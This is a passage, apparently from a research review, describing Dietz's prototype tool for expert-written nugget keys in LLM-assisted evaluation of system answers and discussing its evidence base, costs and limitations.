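The expert reads answers from anonymous systems in random order, highlights useful passages and takes notes. For a report on avocados, one note was "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". A model turns the note into a clear question about how global demand has contributed to crime in Mexico, and the expert can edit the wording. Before saving the nugget, the expert can see which answers the model would match to it, with quotations, which makes it easy to spot nuggets that match every answer or none. The model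 then matches the finished list of nuggets to every answer.

The expert also labels each nugget "must have", "should have" or "avoid". The "avoid" nuggets would let a recall-based score penalize false statements. If an answer about the Mill Bridge falsely reports two deaths in a collapse, an expert who notices can add that claim to the key, and any answer that repeats it will score lower. But the key contains only errors that someone has seen or thought of, so an answer from a new system that falsely reports three deaths in a fire would not be penalized.

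Dietz reports no experiment with the tool, so there are no data on how long experts take, whether two experts would produce similar keys, or whether the resulting rankings match fully human ones. The best indirect evidence comes from Pradeep and colleagues, who found that per-topic tau rose from 0.490 to 0.662 when they kept the human-edited nuggets and automated only the matching. Those assessors had started from a model's draft, which Dietz wants to avoid, but per-topic agreement also improved with nuggets that assessors had written from scratch.

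Researchers disagree about whether drafts do much harm. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour that assessors spent on each draft as a sign that they weren't "rubber stamping" it. But even a careful editor can fail to think of a fact that the draft left out. Writing keys from scratch, at two and a half hours per topic, would have taken about 750 hours for all 301 topics in the 2024 test, not counting any matching.

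With the prototype, an expert who works from the systems' answers may overlook a fact that all of them missed, as TREC's assessors could with pooled answers. Previewing the matches lets the expert word a nugget so that one model can find it, but a different model might not. In the last stage, the expert checks whether the ranking fits their impression of the systems and can change the weights if it doesn't. This may catch a bad key, but it also lets the expert adjust a good one until the expected system wins.
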